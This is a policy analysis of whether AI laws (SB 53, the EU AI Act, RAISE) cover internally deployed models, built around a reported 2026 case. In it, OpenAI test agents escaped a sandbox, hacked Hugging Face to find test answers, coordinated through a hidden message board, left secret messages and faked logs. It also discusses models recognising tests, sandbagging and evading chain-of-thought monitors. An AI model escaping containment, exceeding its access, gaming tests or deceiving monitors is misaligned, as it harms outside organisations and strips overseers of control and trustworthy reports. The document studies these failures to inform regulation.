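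The evidence that the laws have changed what developers do is strongest for what they write. Meta's section on loss of control and Anthropic's compliance framework both appeared at about the right time and match what SB 53 requires, so it is fairly likely that the law contributed to them. This roughly fits Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026), which argues that SB 53 secures only "disclosure of intent". There is only weak evidence that companies report more incidents or take more care with internal use, mainly because the relevant documents are secret.

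There is almost no evidence that the laws have changed developers' costliest decisions. Neither grading describes a developer delaying a release or adding a safeguard because of SB 53 or the EU Code. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its launch, but it used export controls. The laws could be having more effect than outsiders can see, because a company that held back a model to satisfy the AI Office might never say so.

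California may provide better evidence, but Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that the state must still make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. If the 2027 reports give only the number of incidents, officials will not be able to tell from them whether any developer changed its plans. For that, they would need to compare a company's internal risk assessments with what it did next.

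## Do the laws cover models that have not been released?

A developer can use a model for months before any customer does. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and that a company may never release a model at all. People could lose control of a model while it is used only internally, before there is any product to regulate.

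*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why a model can be riskier inside the company than outside it. Staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, because refusals get in the way of research. An internal agent may also have permission to read private code, change experimental code, start training runs and direct other AI systems, which no customer's chatbot can do. Customers, researchers and journalists may notice when a released model misbehaves, but outsiders learn only what the company tells them about an internal model.

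Companies accept weaker safeguards internally because they know their employees and expect them to misuse a model less often than strangers would. This is reasonable for misuse, but it doesn't reduce the risk that a model will cause harm on its own. A filter that stops a criminal from using a model to hack a company also makes it harder for the model to hack one unprompted, so a developer that switches the filter off loses both protections.

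Regulators in some other industries get involved earlier. Kwon and Casper point out that US nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and that drug companies must submit trial protocols and results before and during testing. AI developers don't have to make most of their disclosures until they release a model.

### Three gaps in the laws

Kwon and Casper examined the EU AI Act with its Code of Practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They found three gaps in all four: it is unclear which internal uses the law covers, developers assess systems at fixed points although the systems keep changing, and regulators lack the information to check what developers tell them.

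| Law | Which internal uses it covers | How it deals with changing systems | What regulators don't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Systems a company puts into service for its "own use"; less clear for models | New assessment after a material change, but the developer judges what is material | Detailed Model Reports, which are due only when a model goes on the market |
| SB 53 | Names internal use, but doesn't define "extensively" | Summaries every quarter and a yearly review of the framework | Test data behind the summaries, and which developers the law covers |
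| RAISE Act | Same wording, but only for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same as SB 53 | Test data, and which models registered developers use internally |
| Federal proposal | All advanced developers on paper, but the ban that enforces it applies only to models that leave the company | Yearly updates to Congress | Any developer that officials don't already know about |

SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it reviews risks before it uses a model extensively inside the company, but it doesn't specify whether "extensively" depends on the number of users, the hours of use or the importance of the work. A trial of a new coding agent by ten engineers probably isn't extensive use, but daily reliance on it by 2,000 engineers probably is. The developer has to decide at what point between the two the review is due.

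A similar problem arises when a system changes gradually. Suppose a developer treats an update as material only if it makes an agent more than 5% better at its tasks. It then makes ten updates, each of which improves the agent by 4%:

1.04^10 ≈ 1.48

The agent is now 48% better than the one the developer assessed, although no single update was material. A careful developer would compare each version with the last one it assessed, but a developer could instead compare it with the previous week's version. California's quarterly summaries limit how long such changes can go unreported, but they need only summarise the assessments the developer has made.

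The lack of information is the hardest problem to fix because officials need to know a model's training compute and uses to establish that a law applies, but they can usually demand those facts only from companies the law already covers. New York's register partly solves this by making large developers identify themselves. Illinois, which passed its law after Kwon and Casper's study, will also send in auditors from 2028.

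### Which words decide the question in the EU

SB 53 and the RAISE Act mention internal use. The EU AI Act doesn't, so lawyers have to infer from a few phrases whether it covers unreleased models. The answer depends largely on the difference between a model and an AI system, which is a model combined with whatever makes it usable, such as an interface and tools.

- **Article 2(1)** covers providers that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. For general-purpose models, it mentions only placing on the market.
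- **Article 3(11)** defines putting into service to include supplying a system "for own use".
- **Article 2(6)** exempts systems and models developed and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development".
- **Article 2(8)** exempts research, testing and development "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". Its last sentence brings testing in real-world conditions back under the Act.

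Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) argues that these provisions cover most internal deployment. For example, a developer that gives its engineers a coding agent built on an unreleased model has put an AI system into service for its own use. Recital 97, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into such a system, so the developer would have the duties in Article 55.

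The developer might reply that the agent is exempt because it is only for research. Apollo Research considers this exemption narrow, because Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research. It also cites EU chemicals law, where scientific research means laboratory-scale work, under controlled conditions, that isn't aimed at developing a product. An agent built to study how neural networks work could qualify, but one that helps build the company's next commercial model could not.

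Recital 97 is also the weakest part of this argument. Recitals help judges interpret a law but don't create duties by themselves, and Article 2(1) doesn't mention putting a model into service. Recital 97 also says that the duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes that aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A developer could claim that its coding agent is used only internally and isn't essential to its products or services. This is becoming less believable, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI generates about 90% of the company's code, as Kwon and Casper report.

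Stijn Huijts, of the law firm Geradin Partners, takes the opposite view, concluding that internal research models and testing before release are generally outside the Act. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a paper for the Centre for European Policy (cep), similarly argues that Article 2(8) exempts the test during which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He also argues that the duty to report serious incidents applies only to developers of models already on the market.

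Apollo Research accepts that Article 2(8) exempts work done before any deployment, whether internal or external. It disagrees with Huijts about models that staff already use, so whether a test is exempt depends on the word "prior". Both sides would exempt a developer's test of a new model that nobody has yet used for ordinary work. If 500 engineers have been using the model for a month, the test no longer comes before the model was put into service, so on Apollo Research's reading the Act applies.

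Apollo Research has the better argument about models in everyday use, because "own use" would otherwise mean much less for the companies that build AI than for, say, a bank that builds its own credit-scoring system. But Küsters is right that this leaves a serious gap, since developers run their most demanding tests of dangerous capabilities before release. He compares AI unfavourably with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as those involving certified aircraft.

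Even under Apollo Research's reading, the Act applies only if the model has a link to the EU, such as staff there who use it or receive its output. A US developer might avoid the Act for a while by keeping an internal model away from its European offices.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* summarises the company's account. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks so that it could measure the models' full ability, and had confined the models to a sandbox without internet access. They reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test.

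Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. It stopped the attack itself, days before OpenAI connected it to its own test. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged its role on 21 July. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026) cites a Reuters report that an OpenAI agent had also compromised a customer of a second company, Modal.

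According to Küsters, two OpenAI employees revealed in a presentation on 5 August that the agents had set up a shared message board inside the company's systems and used it to share what they had learned with each other. OpenAI's monitoring didn't flag the activity. Staff found it about two months later, while investigating an outage. They removed the board, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days. Some agents had written in their reasoning that what they were doing was illegitimate, but nobody noticed this among the millions of records.

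METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an outside investigation in late August. About 1,200 agents had found the message board and 700 had joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The agents had also left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

We can learn more from this investigation about the agents than about the company. OpenAI limited it to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded, so we can't tell from their report whether OpenAI should have stopped the agents earlier.

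Other cases soon became public.

- Anthropic disclosed in July that its Claude models had left their test environments and got into the systems of three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.
- Meta also disclosed that its agents had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, Mission Local reports.
- In May, OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website, according to a Reuters report that Mission Local cites.
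- In June, an OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian government portal for health statistics. Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, found this case in the state's complaint against the company.

The complaint also claims that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI says it has not identified another incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. The loss of control was temporary in every case, so these incidents are near the mild end of Stix and colleagues' scale. But in the Hugging Face case, an outside company had to stop the attack because OpenAI didn't know it was happening.

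### Was the Hugging Face break-in a critical safety incident?

SB 53's reporting duty covers unreleased models, and a developer's report must state whether the incident involved internal use. Whether the break-in had to be reported in California therefore depended on whether it was a "critical safety incident". AGORA's copy of the statute gives four definitions of that term.

**Tampering with model weights** means accessing, changing or removing a frontier model's weights without authorisation, where this results in death or bodily injury. Nobody has reported an injury from the break-in, so this definition does not apply.

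**Harm from a catastrophic risk.** The agents' conduct arguably qualified, since the law's list includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. But the known damage was far below $1 billion, and no one died.

A **loss of control** incident occurs when people lose control of a frontier model and this causes death or bodily injury. The first condition fairly describes what happened at OpenAI, but the incident doesn't count because nobody was injured. If an agent destroyed a bank's records and caused $900 million of damage, that wouldn't count either, because nobody was physically hurt and the damage is below the threshold for a catastrophe.

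**Deceiving the developer.** A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. No injury is required.

Legislators deliberately included the injury conditions. In a press release about an earlier version of SB 53, the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, listed major cyberattacks and loss of control as reportable incidents without mentioning injuries. A later amendment narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

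The remaining definition concerns deceiving the developer. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined it in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and found each of its conditions uncertain. Some of that uncertainty has since been resolved.

The first condition is deception. In July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, and Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might simply have used every available means to solve the task. The August finding that agents had faked parts of their logs makes deception much more likely. OpenAI staff rely on logs to see what an agent has done, so a false log could easily undermine their monitoring.

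Commentators disagree about whether the exclusion for evaluations covers OpenAI's test. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking on set tasks, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The wording supports them, because "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer, not hacking. If the exclusion covered every evaluation, a developer would have to report deception during a test only if it caused injury or catastrophic damage.

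The condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena stress that the break-in caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far short of a catastrophe. But 700 agents carried out a joint attack that nobody had ordered, and OpenAI called it "an unprecedented cyber incident" in a statement quoted by Common Dreams. This seems like good evidence that a much larger attack has become more likely. However, the law doesn't define the baseline for measuring an increase in risk, or how large an increase is material.

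California decided that OpenAI had no duty to report the hack. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a state Assembly hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold". The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

That principle is reasonable. Arnold and Llerena cite a METR finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests, and an office that received a report of every attempt would struggle to find the serious ones. But the principle doesn't settle whether this incident met the definition about deception. Snow also spoke more than two weeks before METR's findings about the logs came out. Given those findings, there is a good case that OpenAI should have filed a report, though a court could still side with the state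 on catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena identify a deeper flaw, which is that officials would often need the details in a report to know whether an incident involved deception or an increased risk. In practice, the developer alone makes the first judgement about whether it has to report an incident. If it concludes that it doesn't, the office may never learn about the incident.

New York and Illinois use the same definition as California, so their shorter deadline of 72 hours would not have helped.

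### The same facts under other definitions

SB 1047, the bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a broader definition. It covered a model autonomously doing something no user had requested, and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. The break-in fits both descriptions, because OpenAI had asked the models to hack within a test but not to attack another company, and the sandbox failed to contain them.

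For SB 1047 to cover it, the incident would also have had to demonstrably increase the risk of a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks. This resembles SB 53's catastrophic-risk condition, so a developer could have raised the same objection. But SB 1047 did not require proof of deception, and it had no exclusion for evaluations. Wiener told Mission Local that he believes the bill would have covered the incident. He is probably right, though this is less certain than he suggests.

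The original RAISE bill, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, used almost the same list. It required "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm, which it defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Both bills gave the developer 72 hours to report. The final RAISE Act replaced this definition with SB 53's.

The EU's Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A break-in that exposes confidential test answers may cause none of these. The Code's broader definition also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks.

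| Definition | What would have to be shown | Does the Hugging Face break-in fit? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, loss of control | A death or bodily injury | No |
| SB 53, deceiving the developer | Deception, outside a test designed to provoke it, and materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguably |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Unrequested autonomous behaviour or a critical failure of controls, and an increased risk of critical harm | Probably |
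| Original RAISE bill | Much the same as SB 1047 | Probably |
| EU AI Act | One of the listed serious harms | Doubtful |
| EU Code of Practice | A serious cybersecurity breach | Yes, if the Act covers the model |

Meta, which has not signed the Code, could argue that an agent's unauthorised access to an outside system is not a serious incident under the Act unless one of the listed harms follows. OpenAI and Anthropic would find that argument difficult to make because they have signed the Code.

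In OpenAI's case, the main question is whether the Act covered the models. OpenAI named two models, and CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that only one of them was unreleased, although Küsters treats the break-in as the work of an unreleased model. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market, its test didn't take place "prior to" release, so the exemption in Article 2(8) would not apply to it.

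OpenAI could answer that it never sold the version it was testing, which was modified to refuse fewer requests. This answer is weak because Article 55 requires adversarial testing, and under the Code, testers should use the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. It would be strange if the Act required such tests but did not cover a cyberattack that happened during one.

The unreleased model is a harder case. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* describes it as an internal prototype that OpenAI didn't plan to release. If staff already used it for ordinary work, Apollo Research's reading would cover it. If OpenAI had only tested it, Article 2(8) probably exempted it.

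The rule about real-world testing probably does not close this gap. The Act defines real-world testing as testing a system temporarily outside a laboratory in order to gather data, which suggests a planned trial. Although the agents did reach the real world, an escape from a sandbox is hard to describe in that way.

Kwon and Casper note that the Code requires incident reports throughout a model's lifecycle, even if the developer never releases the model. However, the Code can only add detail to duties the Act already imposes, so it can't extend them to a model the Act exempts. Küsters is therefore correct that the AI Office has no clear right to a report about a pure prototype, but his conclusion is too broad for the incident as a whole.

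OpenAI told the Commission about the break-in before it told the public on 21 July. OpenAI probably met the Code's five-day deadline for reporting such breaches if the period began when it connected the attack to its own test. But someone who thought OpenAI should have suspected its agents sooner would say the period began earlier. Küsters wants the Commission to specify, in guidance or in the Code, how developers should report incidents from tests before release. Otherwise, officials will continue to depend on what companies choose to tell them.

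### Attempts to close the gap

Wiener defended SB 53 to KQED in July, soon after the break-in, calling it a strong law and saying he had worked hard to write a meaningful bill that Newsom would sign. By September he was more critical, and told Mission Local that people who had dismissed his warnings as science fiction had been wrong. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's original bill, called the veto of SB 1047 a mistake.

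Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the law's yearly review covers only the definitions of the models and developers it applies to, not the definition of a critical safety incident. The legislature would have to change that definition without a recommendation from the review.

OpenAI asked for such a change in a statement on 21 August, calling on California to make developers monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as the first major AI developer to ask for changes to SB 53. OpenAI also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout development, so that models can't get around a company's internal controls.

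The title of Constantin's article may overstate how far OpenAI has moved. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but Diario TI points out that its August 2025 letter to Newsom warned about a patchwork of state rules without naming SB 53. Diario TI sees the new request as a change of emphasis, since there is no record that OpenAI formally opposed SB 53.

The request would cover models at the right stage, but OpenAI defines serious incidents narrowly, as cases where a model's conduct could both bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

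| Event | Covered by OpenAI's definition? |
|---|---|
| Agents break into Hugging Face to find test answers | Yes |
| An agent hacks a government health portal | Yes, if confidential data was at risk |
| Agents hijack a public website | Only if confidential data was at risk |
| An agent switches off its developer's monitoring | No, because no other organisation is involved |
| An agent copies itself to a server the developer owns | No, for the same reason |

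The last two events are the ones in which people could lose control before any outsider is harmed. OpenAI's request for better internal cybersecurity might make these events less likely, but under this definition developers would not have to monitor for them. The published wording also doesn't say whether a developer would have to report what its monitoring finds to the state, so a developer that detected escapes might be able to keep them to itself.

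Arnold and Llerena would base reporting rules on what officials need to learn. They would require developers to report unexpected behaviour, advanced capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity, and failures of safety measures, even if no one has been harmed. Deception or loss of control would be enough to require a report, but neither would be necessary. To keep the burden manageable, developers could send a short notice first and details later, or report less urgent events periodically. An agency with rulemaking power could then drop categories that turn out to be uninformative.

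This would have covered the Hugging Face case without any argument about whether the agents were deceptive. It would also produce many more reports, and the state would need staff who could understand them. Arnold and Llerena recognise this and suggest relying partly on outside auditors. They also warn that a developer might search less thoroughly for problems if finding one creates a duty to report it, so they want the law to set minimum requirements for risk assessments.

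Neither proposal seems to have become law so far. In their November report on implementing SB 53, Singer and colleagues still list better reporting of serious incidents as something California needs to achieve. In September, Wiener, Bores and the Illinois legislator Daniel Didech called on leading developers to agree to an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

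On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under older laws instead, claiming that its careless testing was a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law. Bonta calls the break-in "entirely foreseeable" and wants the court to impose penalties and make OpenAI change its practices (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found.

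These claims concern how OpenAI behaved, so they don't depend on whether it had released the models or whether anyone was injured. The suit could also reveal much more than the few basic facts SB 53 requires in an incident report, because the state can demand internal documents. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that this could produce a fuller account of what happened. If the two sides settle before trial, much of that account may never become public.

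## Can a developer comply and still lose control of its model?

No authority has found that OpenAI broke SB 53, although about 700 of its agents attacked another company. Critics of the current laws think that other developers could lose control of their models just as lawfully. Their argument has three premises:

1. The laws require a process. Developers must write a plan, assess risks and report on them.
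2. The developer largely decides how much risk is acceptable.
3. No agreed measurement shows that a model will stay under human control.

If all three are true, a developer can do everything the law requires and still release or internally use a model that people can't control.

The laws mostly require developers to follow a process, although the EU Code also requires them to hold back a model that fails their own criteria.

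The weakest premise is that the developer decides how much risk is acceptable. This is true in the US states, whose laws set no limit on risk and don't require developers to get their own limits approved. In the EU, however, the AI Office can now challenge a developer's limit. If it rejected a limit that allowed a lot of risk, the developer would no longer make the final decision. So far, the Office has publicly only asked questions.

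Developers still have a lot of freedom, as OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) illustrates. The company set capability thresholds for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It put long-range autonomy, self-replication, undermining safeguards and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly in a test) in a separate group, for which it was still developing tests. One of its five criteria for setting thresholds was that the risk be measurable. A developer that reasons this way will make its weakest commitments on the risks it understands least, including several that concern loss of control.

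The argument would still hold if officials set the limits themselves, because it depends most on the premise about measurement. Suppose the AI Office let a model evade its monitoring in at most one task in a million. To be 95% confident that a model met this limit, testers would need about three million tasks in a row without an evasion, and the model would have to behave in the test as it does in real use.

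### What is a passed test worth?

The critics conclude only that a developer can comply and still lose control of its model. Every safety rule has a similar limit. Some dangerous medicines, for example, pass their trials. The important question is how much less likely a model is to be dangerous if its developer complies.

Imagine 1,000 models, of which 10% are dangerous. A test catches 60% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. Of the 100 dangerous models, 40 pass. Of the 900 safe models, 855 pass. The chance that a model is dangerous if it has passed is:

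40 / (40 + 855) ≈ 4.5%

If the models recognise the test and behave well during it, the test might catch only 20% of the dangerous ones. Then 80 of them pass:

80 / (80 + 855) ≈ 8.6%

Passing the first test more than halves the chance that a model is dangerous, but passing the second hardly changes it. Both developers could truthfully report that their model had passed its test. For a pass to lower the chance of danger to 1%, the test would have to catch about 91% of dangerous models.

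The 10% is an assumption, because nobody knows the real share of dangerous models. A different share would change the results but not the pattern. If 1% of models were dangerous, a pass in the better test would lower the chance that a model is dangerous to about 0.4%.

The calculation also assumes that developers never release a model that fails, but they usually retrain it and test it again. Suppose they do this with all 105 models that the better test flagged, and that retraining makes 30 of the 60 dangerous ones safe while the other 30 stay dangerous but now pass. If the 45 safe ones pass too, developers release all 1,000 models, of which 70 (7%) are dangerous. Withholding the flagged models would have cut the number of dangerous models released from 100 to 40. Retraining and retesting them achieves only half that reduction, even though every developer has followed the rules.

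### Do models recognise tests?

Models can often tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell records of 413 tests from records of 333 real conversations or coding sessions. Each model's score was how often it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real case, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgment would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones.

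This measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, and a model that can may not think about it otherwise. For that reason, the researchers regard their scores as an upper limit, provided the models answered honestly, which the researchers couldn't check. But models do sometimes raise the subject unprompted. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from mentioning that it was being tested in 20% of cases to 80% over its training. A model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it.

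The evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's thoughts about being tested made it act covertly more often, and adding such thoughts made it act covertly less often. This is good evidence of cause and effect because the researchers changed the thoughts themselves. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) mentions similar work on open-weight reasoning models that found small effects at most.

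*SayDo* (2026), which tested models on hazardous tasks in chat and in simulated robot control, found signs of both. In cases where researchers could read a model's reasoning, models suspected a test in 19% of single exchanges and 6% of longer robot tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which accounted for most of these cases, acted unsafely 24% of the time when it suspected a test and 39% when it didn't. Yet suspicion had no systematic effect on outcomes. In one case, a model reasoned that it was probably in a simulated test and that refusing might be correct, but still carried out the unsafe instruction.

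If suspicion caused the whole difference for DeepSeek's model, a test it always recognised would understate its unsafe behaviour by more than a third. That error would be serious, but smaller than the fall from 60% to 20% in the calculation above, so 20% is a pessimistic assumption for today's models. It may become more realistic, because newer models are better at recognising tests.

### GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor

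If a test can't establish how a model will behave, a developer can monitor the model while it works. Much of this monitoring relies on the chain of thought, which may show that a model is planning something before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the model it released in September, says that monitoring Astra this way is harder than monitoring its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

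Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that Astra scored 60.9% on OpenAI's measure of this control, compared with 16.1% for Sol. When OpenAI's testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors in sabotage tasks. Because Astra was following instructions, these results don't show that it evades monitoring of its own accord.

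OpenAI also judges Astra to be better aligned, meaning more likely to do what its makers intend. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But part of that drop could come from the weaker monitoring. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitors flagged 80 cases, while Astra received 40 flags. If the monitors flagged the same share of Astra's misbehaviour, it misbehaved 50 times. If they flagged only 40%, it misbehaved 100 times, as often as Sol. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra respects security limits, so some improvement is likely, but the flags alone can't show how much.

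The law did not stop OpenAI from making this trade. SB 53 sets no minimum for how easily people must be able to monitor a model, and under the EU Code a developer should disclose such a change in its Model Report. OpenAI disclosed the change publicly. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the phrase "a substantial decrease" from the safety report. Transparency rules can ensure that people learn a safeguard has weakened, but they don't restore the safeguard.

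Astra's design lets the model do more of its reasoning in a form people can't read. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because competitors might take this approach further until nobody can follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry-wide standard. Without such a standard, each developer can make its models slightly harder to monitor than its rivals' and remain within the law.

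### Safeguards that weaken in ordinary use

A developer could also lose control of its model because of how it organises its work, even if the model had passed every test. To study this possibility, Carlucci and colleagues applied three methods from industrial safety engineering to a coding agent inside a typical AI company. They based the company on public documents from several developers, and assumed it already had monitoring, human review and restricted environments for at least some agents.

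With the first method they checked whether the documents described complete lines of responsibility, and found about 50 gaps. For four important actions the documents named nobody in charge:

- setting the policy on who and what gets access
- assessing catastrophic risk and writing the quarterly summaries
- pausing or restricting an agent
- reporting incidents

The companies may well have people in these roles. But the law requires the quarterly summaries and incident reports, so outsiders should be able to see who is responsible. The documents also named someone who could extend an agent's use but nobody who could reduce it.

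The second method looks for ways a safety action could fail. For example, even when every part of the system works as designed, a team might shut down an agent too late because the warning sat in a queue or because staff had to get approval first.

The researchers used the third method to ask how normal work could gradually weaken good safeguards. Staff grant exceptions to access rules and forget to withdraw them. A new model replaces the one the monitors were set up for. Reviewers read the agent's explanation alongside its code and end up confirming the explanation instead of checking the code. Over months, the agent writes many of the tests that the company later uses to judge the agent's work.

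A growing volume of changes has a similar effect. Suppose five reviewers have a combined 35 working hours a day. They can spend about ten minutes on each change if the agent submits 200 a day, but only about two minutes if it submits 1,000. In both cases, the company can truthfully report that a person reviews every change.

Carlucci and colleagues haven't confirmed that any of these problems occur in a real company, and they note that other analysts might have found different ones. Their third method also assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the safeguards, so an agent that was trying to could cause worse problems. The study is most useful as a list of things to check, few of which would appear in a model's test results or a published framework.

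### Can anyone measure the risk with a score?

A common score would weaken the critics' argument, because regulators could set a limit and compare developers against it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose one in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*. They reason that a loss of control requires three things at once: a motive that differs from what people want, the capability to do harm, and the ability to evade monitoring. They measured these in 13 models with 29 sets of tasks and multiplied the three results. A model that scores 0.4 for motive, 0.6 for capability and 0.4 for evasion gets about 0.10 overall.

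To find out whether the score predicts failure, the researchers tested each model on 400 simulated cases. A model failed a case if it completed a harmful task and a monitoring program didn't detect it. Models with higher scores failed more often, with a correlation of 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation fell to 0.57 when the researchers compared individual scenarios instead of each model's average, so the score is better at ranking models than at predicting where a particular model will fail.

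Overall scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17, and more capable models didn't always score higher. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were about equally capable, but Gemini 3 Pro failed more often, mainly because it was more likely to evade monitoring. This is a problem for laws that select models by training compute, because models of similar size may pose different risks.

The study is the best attempt so far to quantify loss of control, but its score isn't ready for use in law. It covered only 13 models, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.54 to 0.95. All the failures happened in simulations, some of which gave the model instructions that encouraged the harmful behaviour. The models were also older than today's most advanced models. And a score of 0.10 doesn't mean a 10% chance of losing control, because nobody has real cases to calibrate it against. A regulator could use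 such a score to decide which models to examine first, but not to show that a model is safe enough to release.

### Was the plan followed, and was it good enough?

The most common proposal for closing the gap is an independent audit. An auditor can do two very different tasks: check whether a developer followed its framework, or judge whether the framework is good enough. Suppose a developer's framework commits it to running 1,000 test tasks and releasing the model only if it evades monitoring in fewer than 1% of them. An auditor doing the first task would check that the developer ran the tests and kept to the limit, while one doing the second would judge whether a model that passes is safe enough to release.

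| Did the developer follow the framework? | Is the framework good enough? |
|---|---|
| Did staff run all 1,000 tasks? | Do the tasks resemble what the model will do in real use? |
| Was the result below 1%? | Is 1% low enough for a model that does millions of tasks a day? |
| Did the responsible manager approve the release? | Could that manager have refused? |
| Did the company report the result accurately? | Did the model recognise the test? |

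An ordinary auditor with access to the records can answer the questions in the left column. Those in the right column require AI expertise, and some have no agreed answer. On METR's reading, the audits Illinois will require mainly cover the left column.

Even so, audits of this kind would help, because an auditor who finds that a company skipped half its tests has exposed a real danger, whatever the quality of the framework. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by Americans for Responsible Innovation, quotes the California Report's warning that "Transparency alone is insufficient". The California Report cited the tobacco industry, which distorted public understanding of the evidence against its products.

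*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes going further by having auditors verify a developer's safety claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards, using information that the company doesn't publish. It describes four levels of assurance, from an audit of limited duration to continuous checks that would work even against deception. According to the paper, even the best outside assessments of AI today lack features standard in older industries, such as auditors who draw extensively on confidential information. Singer and colleagues likewise conclude that California needs a stronger group of evaluators and assessors.

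Auditors could also check for the gradual weakening that Carlucci and colleagues describe. The researchers suggest giving auditors figures on how much agent activity the monitors cover, how long staff take to act on an alert, how much agent-written code each reviewer handles, and how many exceptions to the access rules are still open. Developers would publish only summaries, because the full figures could help an attacker. Companies can already measure all of these, and auditors would learn more about control from them than from a framework that hasn't changed for a year.

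An outside test is most useful when it misses dangerous models for different reasons than the developer's own test does. If a second test also catches 60% of dangerous models, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first test's, a model that passes both has about a 1.9% chance of being dangerous. If both tests miss the same models, because the models recognise both as tests, the chance stays at about 4.5%. An auditor who repeats the developer's tests therefore adds little, even if the audit firm is fully independent.

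### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who works inside a company for weeks can see much more than one who receives a finished model. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks trying to get past some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its internal agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic's own staff had presumably missed them, and an audit of the company's paperwork probably would have too.

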